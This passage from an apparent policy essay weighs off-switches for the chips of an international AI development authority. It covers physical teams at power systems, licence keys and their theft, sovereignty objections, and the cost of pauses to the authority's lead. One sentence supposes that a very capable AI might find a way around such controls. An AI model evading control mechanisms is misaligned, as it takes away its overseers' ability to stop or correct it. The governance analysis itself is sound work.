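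Until then, members would need something simpler. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, find that most tools for checking such agreements need years of development, but that physical access can often take their place. Members could post joint teams beside the switchgear and backup generators at every site, with authority to shut off both. This would need no new technology and would work well against a reckless director, but badly against the host government, which could remove the teams before it took over the building.

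### What a switch would cost

An off-switch would give the authority's enemies something new to attack. If somebody destroyed every copy of the keys that sign the licences, the chips would stop for good, and if somebody stole the keys, the members would lose control of the chips. Petrie would keep encrypted backups in several countries, require several parties to act together before anyone could use a key, and give different batches of chips different keys. He also suggests licences that last for days, so that a broken connection would not stop the chips at once. Longer licences make the authority safer from accidents and attacks but also let it run longer after its members decide to stop it.

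A very capable AI, or the people running the authority, might find a way around the controls, so members would be unwise to give up their inspectors and their power to cut off supplies in exchange for an off switch.

Governments might also reject the idea on grounds of sovereignty. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the IAEA works with the consent of states and can't disable a nuclear plant from afar. Chips that foreigners can switch off would be a bigger intrusion than any inspection. This objection is weaker for an authority's own machines, because they would belong to a body the governments created together. It would still trouble the United States, which would host half of the machines and gain the least from a switch.

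The most difficult objection is that an authority its members can stop may be too weak to do its job. MacAskill warns that bureaucracy could cause an international project to fall behind its competitors. Investors might also pay less for shares in a company that three governments could close. Part of the answer is that stopping is one of the authority's jobs. MacAskill wants the project to have a large lead so that it can slow down at dangerous moments, and thinks even pauses of a few months could be hugely valuable.

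That answer depends on how far ahead the authority is. If its nearest rival were six months behind, a one-month shutdown would use up a sixth of the lead, and the members who cared most about safety would hesitate to help a rival they trusted less. Their threat to use the switch would be hard to believe, even if the switch worked perfectly. With no serious rival, a shutdown would do them much less harm, and the threat would be credible. The IOCCR proposal therefore aims to bring in all the leading AI states, including the United States and China. That would make the switch far more useful, but those two governments would also lose the most by letting others hold it.
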